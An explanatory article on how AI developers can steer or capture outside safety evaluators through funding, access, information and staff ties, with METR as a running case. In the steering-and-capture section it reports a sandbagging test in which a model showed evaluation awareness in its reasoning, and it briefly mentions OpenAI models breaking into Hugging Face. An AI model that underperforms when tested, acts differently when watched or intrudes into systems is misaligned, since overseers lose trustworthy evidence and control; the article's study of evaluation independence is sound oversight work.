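# How AI developers can influence the safety evaluations of their own models, and what limits it

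## What an outside safety evaluation is and how a developer can influence it

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it, and whether the protections around the model hold. Researchers usually give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests a model it did not build. Governments and customers want outside evaluations because the developer, the company that builds the model, has an interest in its own model scoring well. But the evaluator depends on the developer for the model, information about it and often money or free computing. This dependence gives the developer several ways to influence what the evaluator tests and publishes.

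Evaluations differ in what they measure. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), lists the main kinds. Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs a task, such as answering graduate-level science questions. Safeguard tests, or red-teaming, try to get past a model's protections. Propensity evaluations estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and human uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with the model than with another tool, such as an internet search. Some evaluators also examine the company. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studied how four developers used and monitored AI agents internally.

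A score also depends on the instructions, the software tools around the model, and the amount of computation it may use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. Whoever sets the budget therefore influences the result.

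Developers' internal teams run the core tests under the developers' own safety frameworks. Outside evaluators include nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities; government bodies such as the AI Security Institute; and companies such as the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff are to work inside the developer Anthropic. Scale, a company that agreed to test models for the US government's institute, told developers that they could "choose whether to share the results" with that institute. The group that runs a test may not have written it, and a nonprofit that runs a developer's own test is only partly independent of that developer. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four arrangements for writing tests: a government institute writes them alone, it writes them with contractors, outside groups write them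 on grants, or the developers write them.

Developers use the results when making decisions about release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out a process for the forum's members, all of them AI companies. A model that crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons, needs additional protections, and the developer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer may make the model refuse certain requests or postpone the launch, but the decision is its own. According to NPR, no law requires outside evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. After its first year of testing, the AI Security Institute judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for even a good result to certify a system as safe.

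### One engagement, step by step

There are no common rules for how evaluators and developers work together, so terms vary, but most engagements pass through roughly the same stages.

The developer decides whether it wants an outside evaluation, when, and for what purpose, and then chooses the evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum names three purposes, which are to confirm the developer's own tests, to probe the model with independent methods, or to add expertise that the developer lacks. The purpose limits what the evaluator can find. The forum concedes that a reviewer who only reads the developer's methods cannot catch errors that appear when the tests run. For gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its worst-case experiments rather than repeat them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few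 organisations outside the large developers have the necessary infrastructure. That is a fair reason, and the reviewers' comments did change the procedure, but OpenAI still decided what role they would have.

A developer can also influence an evaluation through payment. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as compute credits (free or discounted use of its models), and some decline it. It promises that "No payment is ever contingent on the results". That promise covers the fee for the current job, but not whether OpenAI will hire the assessor again. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them.

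The evaluator normally picks its own staff, though from a small pool. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Sometimes the developer picks the people itself, as OpenAI did when it invited a panel of specialists to test biological scenarios on its models.

The developer and the evaluator then agree on which version of the model the evaluator will get, whether its protections will be on, which documents will come with it, and how long access will last. By default, OpenAI provides models that are ready for the public. It grants more access where the evaluation needs it, such as a version that answers even harmful requests. Time matters as much as the version. In an early estimate, the AI Security Institute said that a round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, while full red-teaming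 by experts or a human uplift study can take several weeks. A developer that hands over the model ten days before launch therefore rules out the slower methods, intentionally or not.

The evaluator is in charge during testing, but the developer can still influence the work. OpenAI sends evaluators advice on drawing out a model's best performance and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This influence probably helps, because a weak set-up understates what a model can do, so the advice makes a worrying result more likely. The developer might also watch the test as it happens, which is less welcome. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that when evaluators lack privacy, their independence and their results are both hard to trust fully. A developer that can read the questions as they arrive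 could prepare an answer to the findings, or train the next model on the test.

The evaluator then writes a draft, and the developer reads it. OpenAI reviews and approves outside publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract excerpts it has released, both the evaluator's work product and the terms of the contract are confidential information. In METR's 2026 pilot, by contrast, the four companies could have their non-public information removed but had no right to approve the final industry-wide report.

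Developers often summarise the findings of an outside evaluation in the system card, the report they issue with a new model. Some evaluators also publish a fuller account of their own, but most readers will see only the developer's summary.

Finally, the developer can influence the evaluator through the prospect of another contract. The evaluator needs the developer's consent again to test the next model before release, and the developer can use another evaluator or none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

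### Capture and steering

A developer can influence either an evaluation or the evaluator. *Steering* means shaping one evaluation's scope, conditions or reporting, whether or not the evaluator's judgement is biased. *Capture* means a lasting bias in an evaluator's judgement or choices towards the interests of the developer it evaluates.

Suppose a developer hires a laboratory to test whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. They agree to test the model on written questions but not on its ability to spot mistakes in photographs of an experiment, because the developer says that feature is still changing. The laboratory tests the written questions carefully and correctly reports that the model adds little help. However, the danger came from the model's ability to spot mistakes in photographs. The developer steered the evaluation by limiting its scope, even though the scientists'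 judgement was sound.

Suppose another laboratory has every kind of access it could want and has tested the same developer's models for four years. Its staff like their counterparts at the developer and have come to share their view that borderline results usually turn out not to matter. When a new model scores on the line between moderate and high risk, the team rates it "moderate", though it would have rated the same results "high" if they came from a company it had never worked with. The team has been captured, even though nobody asked it for anything.

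Steering and capture need different remedies. In the steering case, a different laboratory would have worked under the same scope and missed the same danger. Wider access would not have helped in the capture case, because the laboratory already had full access. The two can also occur together, when a captured evaluator stops objecting to a narrow scope.

A model can also distort a test without any action by its developer. It may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked for sandbagging in OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 by indicating to it that high scores might block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning traces, the written record of its intermediate steps, showed moderate or stronger signs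 of evaluation awareness in 52% of those samples and in 0% of comparison samples. A misleading score that arises this way does not result from steering or capture. The developer's only role here is to decide whether the evaluator may read the reasoning traces, without which Apollo would have seen only the reassuring answers.

### Four channels

Steering and capture both happen through what the evaluator needs from the developer. *Funding* covers fees, compute credits and the prospect of more work. *Access* covers the model, which protections are switched on or off, and the time allowed. *Information* covers what the developer tells the evaluator and what it lets the evaluator tell the public. *Personnel* covers friendships, shared workplaces and job moves between the two organizations.

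All of these can arise without bad faith on either side. Developers have ordinary reasons to limit what they share. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, to protect training data and model parameters from theft, and notes that a detailed description of a model's protections could help people defeat them. Evaluators also need staff who understand these systems, and most people who do have worked near the companies that build them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the industry.

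The clearest account of influence without pressure comes from METR, an outside evaluator. In a note to its 2026 report, METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies" and that this had affected its choices. It let companies leave the exercise silently, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a weak claim is often just good editing. Still, the relationships had documented effects on the process and the text, although establishing capture would take a pattern across many reports.

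### What experts have said about industry influence on policy

The closest systematic research is on how AI companies influence lawmaking. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, one of them with a group, about how the industry influences US policy. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss and how they measure it, came up in 15 interviews. Academic capture, or influence over researchers who advise policymakers, came up in 10, and information management, the selective sharing or withholding of facts, in 9. Seven interviews raised cultural capture through status, where policymakers defer to people whose expertise or standing they admire.

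These counts show which mechanisms experts thought important, but they don't measure how often a mechanism operates or how well it works. The sample was not random, and the interviewers showed the experts a list of mechanisms before asking. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome, caused by industry influence, that is against the public interest. Most of their interviewees did not think US policy had reached that point.

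Much of what Wei and colleagues describe, such as lobbying and campaign donations, has no counterpart in safety testing. The mechanisms that work through dependence and knowledge are more relevant to evaluations. A company can set the policy agenda by promoting its own safety metrics, and it can likewise shape an evaluation by proposing the test or the threshold. Evaluators who need compute credits are in a similar position to academics who need industry computing power. The study also discusses auditors and model evaluators directly. One interviewee doubted that auditors were independent enough, and another observed that they attend the same events as people in the industry. Two comments from 17 interviews are reason to check for the problem but far too little evidence to assume it exists.

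A practical way to check a developer's influence on an evaluation is to ask what would have happened to the evaluator and the report if the findings had been bad. For METR's pilot, much of the answer is documented. METR takes no fee, so it had none to lose, but it could have lost free tokens and future access. A company that disliked the direction of the work could have withdrawn at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR had agreed not to disclose such a withdrawal.

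## Tracing who pays the evaluator

Some of the funding behind an evaluation is on public record, so it is a good place to start a check. Besides the fee for the job, an evaluator may depend on grants, compute credits, unrelated business with the developer, or donors whose wealth rises with the developer's share price.

### Listing the money

An investigator can trace who pays an evaluator by listing all the income it received, and everything useful it received free, in its last full financial year and the months since. For each item, the investigator records who gave it, how much it was worth, what it was for, and how quickly the giver could stop. The list should also name the document that shows each item, because a line on a website is weaker evidence than a tax return.

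| What to list | Where it shows | What usually stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees | Conflict disclosures in the evaluator's reports; total service income in a US nonprofit's tax return | Each client's name, the rate, any talk of further work |
| Grants | Foundations' tax returns; the evaluator's list of funders | Individual donors, and gifts that pass through an intermediary |
| Compute credits | The evaluator's own statements | Their value, expiry date and conditions |
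| Other business with the developer | Press releases and partnership pages | The size of the contracts |
| Donors' shares in the developer | Foundations' tax returns, share-sale filings, press reports | Small stakes and holdings in private companies |

In the United States the most useful official document is Form 990, the annual return that most tax-exempt organisations file and anyone can read. It separates contributions from fees for services, so a reader can see whether an evaluator gets most of its money from donors or from clients. But the public copy normally omits donors' names. The form also excludes donated services and the free use of equipment from revenue, so compute credits usually don't appear in the totals. Returns are also published late. When CNBC looked up METR's finances in October 2026, the most recent return covered 2024.

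The names of an evaluator's funders have to come from the funders' own records. American private foundations list their grants by recipient and amount on their tax return, Form 990-PF. These records are less useful when a gift passes through an intermediary. METR's *Why donate?* page directs most donors to Every.org, which passes their gifts on in batches, so a record of the transfer would name Every.org instead of the donors.

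Some organisations publish their funding sources. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tests AI models and tracks the industry, has a *Funders* page that lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more. One entry is $600,000 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving for a "compute budget". An evaluator with that kind of grant needs fewer computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. METR also names its main funders, but it doesn't give amounts or dates, so a reader can't tell how much it depends on each of them.

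The check should also cover whoever wrote the test. In July 2024 Anthropic opened a programme to pay outside organisations for new evaluations, including tests of whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, improve weapons of mass destruction or manipulate people. According to Developpez.com's *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*, the company's reason was that demand for good safety tests exceeded supply. That was probably true, and the programme may well have produced tests that nobody else would have funded. But a nonprofit that takes no money from Anthropic could still run a test that Anthropic selected and paid for.

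An evaluator may also have other business with the developer, which is easy to overlook because it may involve a different department. NPR found that Accenture, whose evaluators Anthropic pays to work inside the company, also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. The two companies did not address the potential conflict in their press releases. Accenture could lose this deal, as well as the evaluation fee, after a harsh report.

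### A map of 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traces evaluation funding across the field. Its researchers took 75 public system cards from developers of the most advanced models and matched the 519 evaluations cited in them to the organisations behind them and those organisations' funders.

Developers did about 353 of these evaluations (68%) themselves. Outside evaluators did the remaining 166 or so, a little over two for each system card. Several developers use the same outside evaluators, and in some cases a developer funds an evaluator that helps evaluate it. Most of the outside evaluators' funding comes from the same small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

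The researchers found that funding for evaluators was significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders were assigned to evaluators at random. This comparison matters because even random assignment would leave a few funders with more evaluators than the rest, so a list showing that some funders support many evaluators could reflect chance alone.

This rules out chance but doesn't identify the cause. An innocent explanation is that few foundations care about AI safety testing, and those that do tend to back groups with a track record. Relying on a small set of funders also doesn't mean evaluators depend on developers, since most of a charity's money may come from people with no stake in the industry. The more immediate danger is that several evaluators could lose their income at once if one large donor changed its priorities.

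Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests safety methods for AI companies, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* in the Substack newsletter itbb. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and drew on its assets, which fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The drop in revenue probably looks worse than it was, because American nonprofits generally record a multi-year grant in the year it is promised. But an evaluator living on its reserves would find it harder to refuse a developer's money or object to the developer's terms.

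The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, as its researchers acknowledge. It would miss a confidential contract or an unreported gift of credits, so more evaluators probably have developer funding than it shows. Developers also write the system cards, so the count excludes any evaluation a developer left out of its card. Finally, the count gives a short multiple-choice test the same weight as weeks of expert red-teaming. The 68% is the share of cited evaluations that were internal, which makes it a poor measure of how much of the evidence developers produced themselves.

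### METR's finances

METR's funding is unusually well documented. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in total contributions that METR reported for 2024.

METR has clearly grown, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a commitment may cover several years, while a contribution on a tax return belongs to one. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. That award was larger than all the contributions METR reported for 2024, so part of it must have fallen outside that year. The cryptocurrency news site Protos later doubled the $71 million in new commitments to get an "annualized" $142 million, which it described as a large budget. The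 figure is not a budget, and the doubling assumes that METR would raise the same amount again in the next six months. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. At that rate, the new commitments would pay for one line for fourteen years, or five lines for nearly three.

METR's listed funders include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, along with individuals, pooled funds and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. None of this money comes from the companies METR assesses. CNBC reported that METR said it took no payment from OpenAI in August 2026, when two METR employees and a contractor helped investigate how OpenAI's models had broken into the software platform Hugging Face.

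METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. Its earlier rule was less strict. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Half is a high limit, especially since many of these employees own shares in the company they work for. Barnes acknowledged at the time that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave these donations and free model access as examples.

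METR still gets free use of AI companies' products, and in a disclosure that NPR reported, it wrote that this and its work with nonpublic models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". The disclosure is about incentives, not any particular finding, but it shows why saying that an evaluator takes no money from developers doesn't fully describe its ties to them. METR's funding pages give no value for the free tokens, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its resources they represent.

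The $71 million solves this only in part. With it, METR could pay for extensive use of any model already on sale, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model without the developer's consent. A funding check should therefore list credits for public models, which donations can replace, separately from access to unreleased ones.

### A for-profit evaluator

Vals AI is a startup that builds benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well models perform tasks from particular industries. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 during 2026. The company announced a $40 million funding round in August.

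Vals AI has raised $40 million from investors, who expect a profit, while METR's $71 million came as gifts from donors, who do not expect their money back. Vals AI therefore has to sell something, and its incentives depend heavily on who buys it. A business choosing between two models wants a strict and accurate test, because it will suffer if the model it picks performs badly. A developer paying for a test of its own model would rather see a good score. An evaluator could sell to both, and the share of its revenue from each could change from year to year as it grew.

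Outsiders will find it hard to see a for-profit evaluator's mix of customers, because a private American company files no Form 990 and need not publish its accounts. A client or regulator would have to ask for revenue broken down by type of customer, and for the share that comes from the largest developer. A for-profit evaluator with many customers of modest size could be in a stronger position than a nonprofit with two big donors, because it could publish a bad result and lose any one client without much harm. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the opposite case to CNBC when he asked whether an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report will find that "my business [is] going to dry up".

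### Donors who hold developers' shares

If an evaluator's donor owns shares in a developer, a damaging safety report could lower the value of those shares. This can influence an evaluator who knows about the shares and worries about the next grant, even if the donor never contacts anyone. The shares may have no effect if the donor cares more about safety than about their value, or if the evaluator doesn't know about them.

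The case that has attracted the most attention involves Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2026 a Substack writer, Kevin Bass, claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund the foundation Good Ventures and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the claim without verifying it. Some of the background is better established. Protos cites Forbes reporting that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated it at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion.

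Moskovitz replied: "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Coefficient Giving is legally separate from Good Ventures, but Good Ventures is its founding partner.

Moskovitz's reply answers the charge that he is enriching himself, but it doesn't fully answer the concern about influence. A foundation that holds billions in one company's shares has more to give away when their price rises, and the people who run it know that. Berger's reply is about legal ownership, but two legally separate organisations can still share a founder's money and outlook. These documents don't prove that Moskovitz's shares support METR, and the last step of that claim is the weakest. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's public list of funders,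 though the list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds whose own donors it doesn't name, so an indirect link is possible.

Coefficient Giving also funds Epoch AI, another organisation that tests AI models. Epoch AI lists five grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, totalling about $34.6 million. The largest, $22.7 million for general support, came in October 2026. A major tester of AI models therefore relies on a grantmaker whose founding partner belongs to an Anthropic shareholder's philanthropy. The figures do not show that the proceeds of Anthropic shares paid for the grants, or that Epoch AI softened any result. Because Epoch AI published them, readers can ask about both.

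Two of METR's named funders are also connected to Anthropic through its investors. According to Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first large funding round, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, took part. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Tallinn is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR donations. The announcement doesn't show what either man holds today or how much of METR's income came through these routes. METR's ban on gifts from employees, as worded on its donation page, doesn't mention outside investors. Its conflict-of-interest policy, as quoted by Protos, says more broadly that METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders".

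Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they are evaluating. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they also must not depend on it financially or operationally. A donor's shares in the developer are a less direct tie, and whether an evaluator with a large gift from a shareholder is "financially dependent" on the developer is a matter of interpretation. An evaluation contract could settle this by requiring the evaluator to disclose its major donors and their known holdings.

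Public documents reveal little about these holdings while a developer remains private. The latest available return for Good Ventures reports $10.1 billion in assets and names hundreds of public stocks, but it groups private companies into general categories and does not name Anthropic. That may change, because Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company submits to the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. An S-1 normally lists directors, top executives and holders of more than 5%, so a stake of 0.8% would probably not be in it. Once the shares trade publicly, though, a foundation that itemises its stocks would list them by name. The foundation could also sell the shares more easily, and selling is the simplest way for a donor to end this kind of conflict.

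A stock market listing could also create new conflicts. Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If such a fund paid evaluators, how much it could pay them would depend on the developer's share price, even if the developer had no say in the grants.

Critics of METR also raise a concern unrelated to shares. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that several of METR's main funders have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI. If those donors biased an evaluator, they would presumably push it towards finding danger, whereas a shareholder benefits from reassuring findings. One donor can have both motives, so inferring the direction of a bias from a donor's name alone is risky.

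### Putting a number on dependence

An invented example shows how much the developers' share of an evaluator's funding depends on what the reader counts. An evaluator receives $10 million in cash in one year. Developers pay $2 million of this in fees, a donor who holds shares in a developer gives $5 million, and the remaining $3 million comes from people with no connection to the industry. Developers also provide $4 million in compute credits.

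| What counts as dependence | Calculation | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees alone | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |
| Fees and credits | (2 + 4) ÷ (10 + 4) | 43% |
| Fees, credits and the shareholding donor | (2 + 4 + 5) ÷ (10 + 4) | 79% |

The credits belong in both the numerator and the denominator, because they add to the developers' contribution and to the evaluator's total resources. All three percentages are correct, so an evaluator that wanted to look independent could truthfully publish the first, and a hostile critic the last.

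The second figure is the best measure of what developers themselves could withdraw. The third adds $5 million that only the donor can withdraw, and the donor might not want to, so it would be a mistake to treat that money as if the developer had paid it. A careful report would give both figures, explain the difference, and break them down by company, since an evaluator that gets its $6 million in fees and credits equally from six developers has much less to fear from any one of them.

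The value of the credits is mostly a guess. Developers usually count them at list price, but the evaluator might have bought only a quarter as much computing if it had to pay. Valuing the credits at $1 million instead of $4 million lowers the developers' share of the evaluator's funding from 43% to 27%, but the combined share from developers and the donor falls only from 79% to 73%.

Percentages can also hide the practical effect of losing a funder. If the developers withdrew, this evaluator would have $8 million in cash and no computing credits. Buying the same computing at list price would cost $4 million, leaving $4 million for staff and everything else, down from $10 million. If the donor left too, the remaining $3 million would not pay for the computing. The evaluator's managers have probably made this calculation, and it may affect them more than any single fee.

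### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Other industries have much longer experience with client-pays, an arrangement in which the party being judged chooses and pays its judge. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, offer an unusually clear comparison. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and S&P followed in 1974.

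In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the years between the two changes as a natural experiment. They compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of about 800 corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's on average. After it began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

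A stronger economy or better borrowers can't easily explain S&P's higher ratings, because either would also have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds. The pattern also fits a conflict of interest, since S&P raised its ratings only where the temptation was greater, for bonds likely to bring in higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality. The study shows that S&P rated the same kind of bond higher once the issuer was paying, but it doesn't prove that the new ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too strict before.

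The effect may be larger in AI. A rating agency has thousands of issuers as clients and can survive losing one, while an AI evaluator may have only four or five possible clients. Bonds also default, so investors eventually learn which ratings were too generous. A dangerous capability that an evaluator missed might go undiscovered for years, and by then the developer would have released several newer models. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, whose organisation wants governments to license evaluators, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

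Other differences between rating agencies and AI evaluators point the opposite way. Some of the best-known evaluators take no fee, so the mechanism that Jiang, Stanford and Xie studied applies to them only through credits and access. An AI evaluator can also publish its questions, scores and methods for other researchers to examine, whereas a rating agency delivers a single grade. Bond issuers needed a good rating to sell to many investors, but a developer can release a model without any outside evaluation, so it has less reason to shop for a favourable one. This difference is shrinking as more companies promise outside evaluations.

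The bond study suggests that an evaluator with a conflict of interest is unlikely to call a plainly dangerous model safe, and more likely to give a large client the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result. A reader with limited time should therefore first check borderline results and the clients who pay the most.

### What happens when drug companies sponsor studies

Medicine has the most evidence. In the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) gathered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Cochrane is an international network that combines the results of existing medical research under strict rules.

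Sponsored studies reported favourable results for the product 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often, and their conclusions matched their own results less often. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to tell whether sponsored studies differed, with only four papers and an interval of 0.64 to 2.93.

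Sloppy methods do not seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The bias more likely comes from choices that a quality checklist doesn't catch (called steering in AI evaluation), such as which rival drug to compare with, at what dose, and which results to publish.

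The review's numbers should not be applied to AI. It compares studies that differ in more than their sponsor, and companies may pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. A drug company also often designs and runs the trials it sponsors, so these trials are closer to a developer's internal tests, the 68% in the ICML map, than to an evaluation by a nonprofit that writes its own questions and takes no fee.

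AI safety evaluations are also easier to distort than drug trials because the developer usually wants a different kind of result. A drug company needs to show that its product works, and a careless trial with too few patients will usually fail to show it, so weak methods tend to hurt the sponsor. An AI developer usually wants a safety evaluation to show that its model can't help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and a careless test with too little computing power or a poor set-up will tend to give that result.

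## Checking personal ties, hiring and pressure on staff

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still have ties to them through its staff. Many of the people who can test an advanced model have worked for a developer, own shares in one or have friends there. These ties don't appear in the evaluator's tax returns or lists of grants, so an investigator has to ask about each staff member.

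### Running the check

The check starts with a list of everyone whose judgement could have changed the result, including those who chose the tests, scored the answers, or wrote or edited the conclusions. The list covers a director who decided a finding wasn't worth including, even if they never opened the data, but it usually leaves out an engineer who only kept the servers running.

For each person, the investigator records any past job at a developer, with the dates and the team. The team matters because someone who helped build the protections being tested would be judging their own work, unlike someone who worked in sales.

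The investigator then asks about shares, including options and any shares due later, and should ask about family members' holdings too. Under its *Appendix F conflicts of interest policy*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) normally treats a close family member's financial interest as the staff member's own. The CMA's rules can also cover shares in a company's main competitors. AI evaluators have good reason to copy the rule on competitors, because someone who owns shares in Anthropic and tests a model from OpenAI could gain from a harsh report.

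Job prospects are harder to check. The investigator can ask whether the person has applied to the developer, received an offer or spoken to one of its recruiters in the past year. It's best to ask before the work begins and again before publication, since an offer may arrive in between.

For close relationships, such as a partner, housemate or old friend at the developer, the record needs only the kind of relationship and the part of the company involved, not a name. The investigator should also find out who else works in the evaluator's building.

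Finally, the investigator asks who approved the team. A developer may want to approve any outsider who will work in its offices, and the finished report would not show whether the developer had rejected anyone.

Past employment is the only personal tie that an investigator can easily verify, using CVs and old publications. For shares in a private company, discussions about a job, and friendships, the investigator mostly has to take the person's word. A signed statement helps mainly because the person can face consequences if it is false.

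### How a tie can change a judgement

Deliberate favour is the simplest case and probably the rarest. Suppose an evaluator kept $3 million in shares from an old job at the developer, and a harsh report would lower the share price by 2%. Publishing it would cost her $60,000, so she might soften the wording on purpose. A colleague who compared her draft with the data could catch this. Few evaluations would move a large developer's share price by as much as 2%, so her temptation is probably smaller than her holding suggests.

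Shared assumptions are harder to catch because they don't involve deliberate favours. A scientist who spent four years on a developer's safety team learned there which dangers to test for and what score should cause concern. If her old team never considered a particular route to a weapon, she may not think of testing it either. Selling her shares would not change this, and she can't declare a bias that she doesn't know she has. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly treats financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure and recusal, but political and ideological ones as harder to identify and contain. It also calls for research into how cognitive biases affect AI evaluators, building on older work about auditors.

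The hope of a later job with a developer can influence people who have no tie to it yet. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists this hope among the threats to an assessor's independence. An evaluator who wants to work for a developer may avoid annoying the people who might hire her. But she might also become stricter if the developer likes to hire people who find problems others miss.

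Research in finance supports both possibilities. In 2016 Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia published *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, a study of credit analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated. Using other agencies' ratings of the same companies as a benchmark, the researchers found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before the move, but found no sign that they did so for the other companies they covered.

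Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues had found mostly the opposite a year earlier, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the SEC, the American securities regulator, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misstated accounts. They measured how hard the lawyers had pushed by the share of losses the SEC recovered, whether it named the chief executive as a defendant, and whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case. Overall, lawyers who later joined private law firms had been tougher, although part of the sample showed some signs of leniency.

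The results may differ because the two groups were trying to impress different employers. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC has reason to hire lawyers who were tough opponents, while the credit analysts were joining the company they had judged. Neither study could assign jobs at random, and ambitious lawyers may be both tougher and more likely to leave. Still, the findings suggest that an investigator should worry more about job talks with the developer under evaluation than about a general wish to work in the industry.

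An evaluator can test its own scoring for favouritism with a method like the one in the credit study. Someone without ties to the developers rescores a sample of borderline results from several of them, with the companies' names removed. If the original scorer was more lenient than the second only on models from the developer they have ties to, those ties may be the reason. Rescoring won't reveal a test that nobody thought to run, so it is much better at catching favours than at catching shared assumptions.

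### What METR has disclosed

METR has disclosed personal ties between its staff and the companies it assesses. In a report that NPR examined, METR wrote that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI company staff. It also wrote that some of the staff and collaborators directly involved in the evaluation "have close personal relationships with AI company staff". METR had recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it balances "required skills and potential bias".

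A shared office creates a risk of leaks as well as bias. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of information, from public to internally siloed, and rules that primarily address leaks in conversation and through METR's computer systems. These rules help keep a developer's secrets from a rival's employee at the next desk, but they can't do much to stop people who eat lunch together every day from gradually coming to see the same risks as normal.

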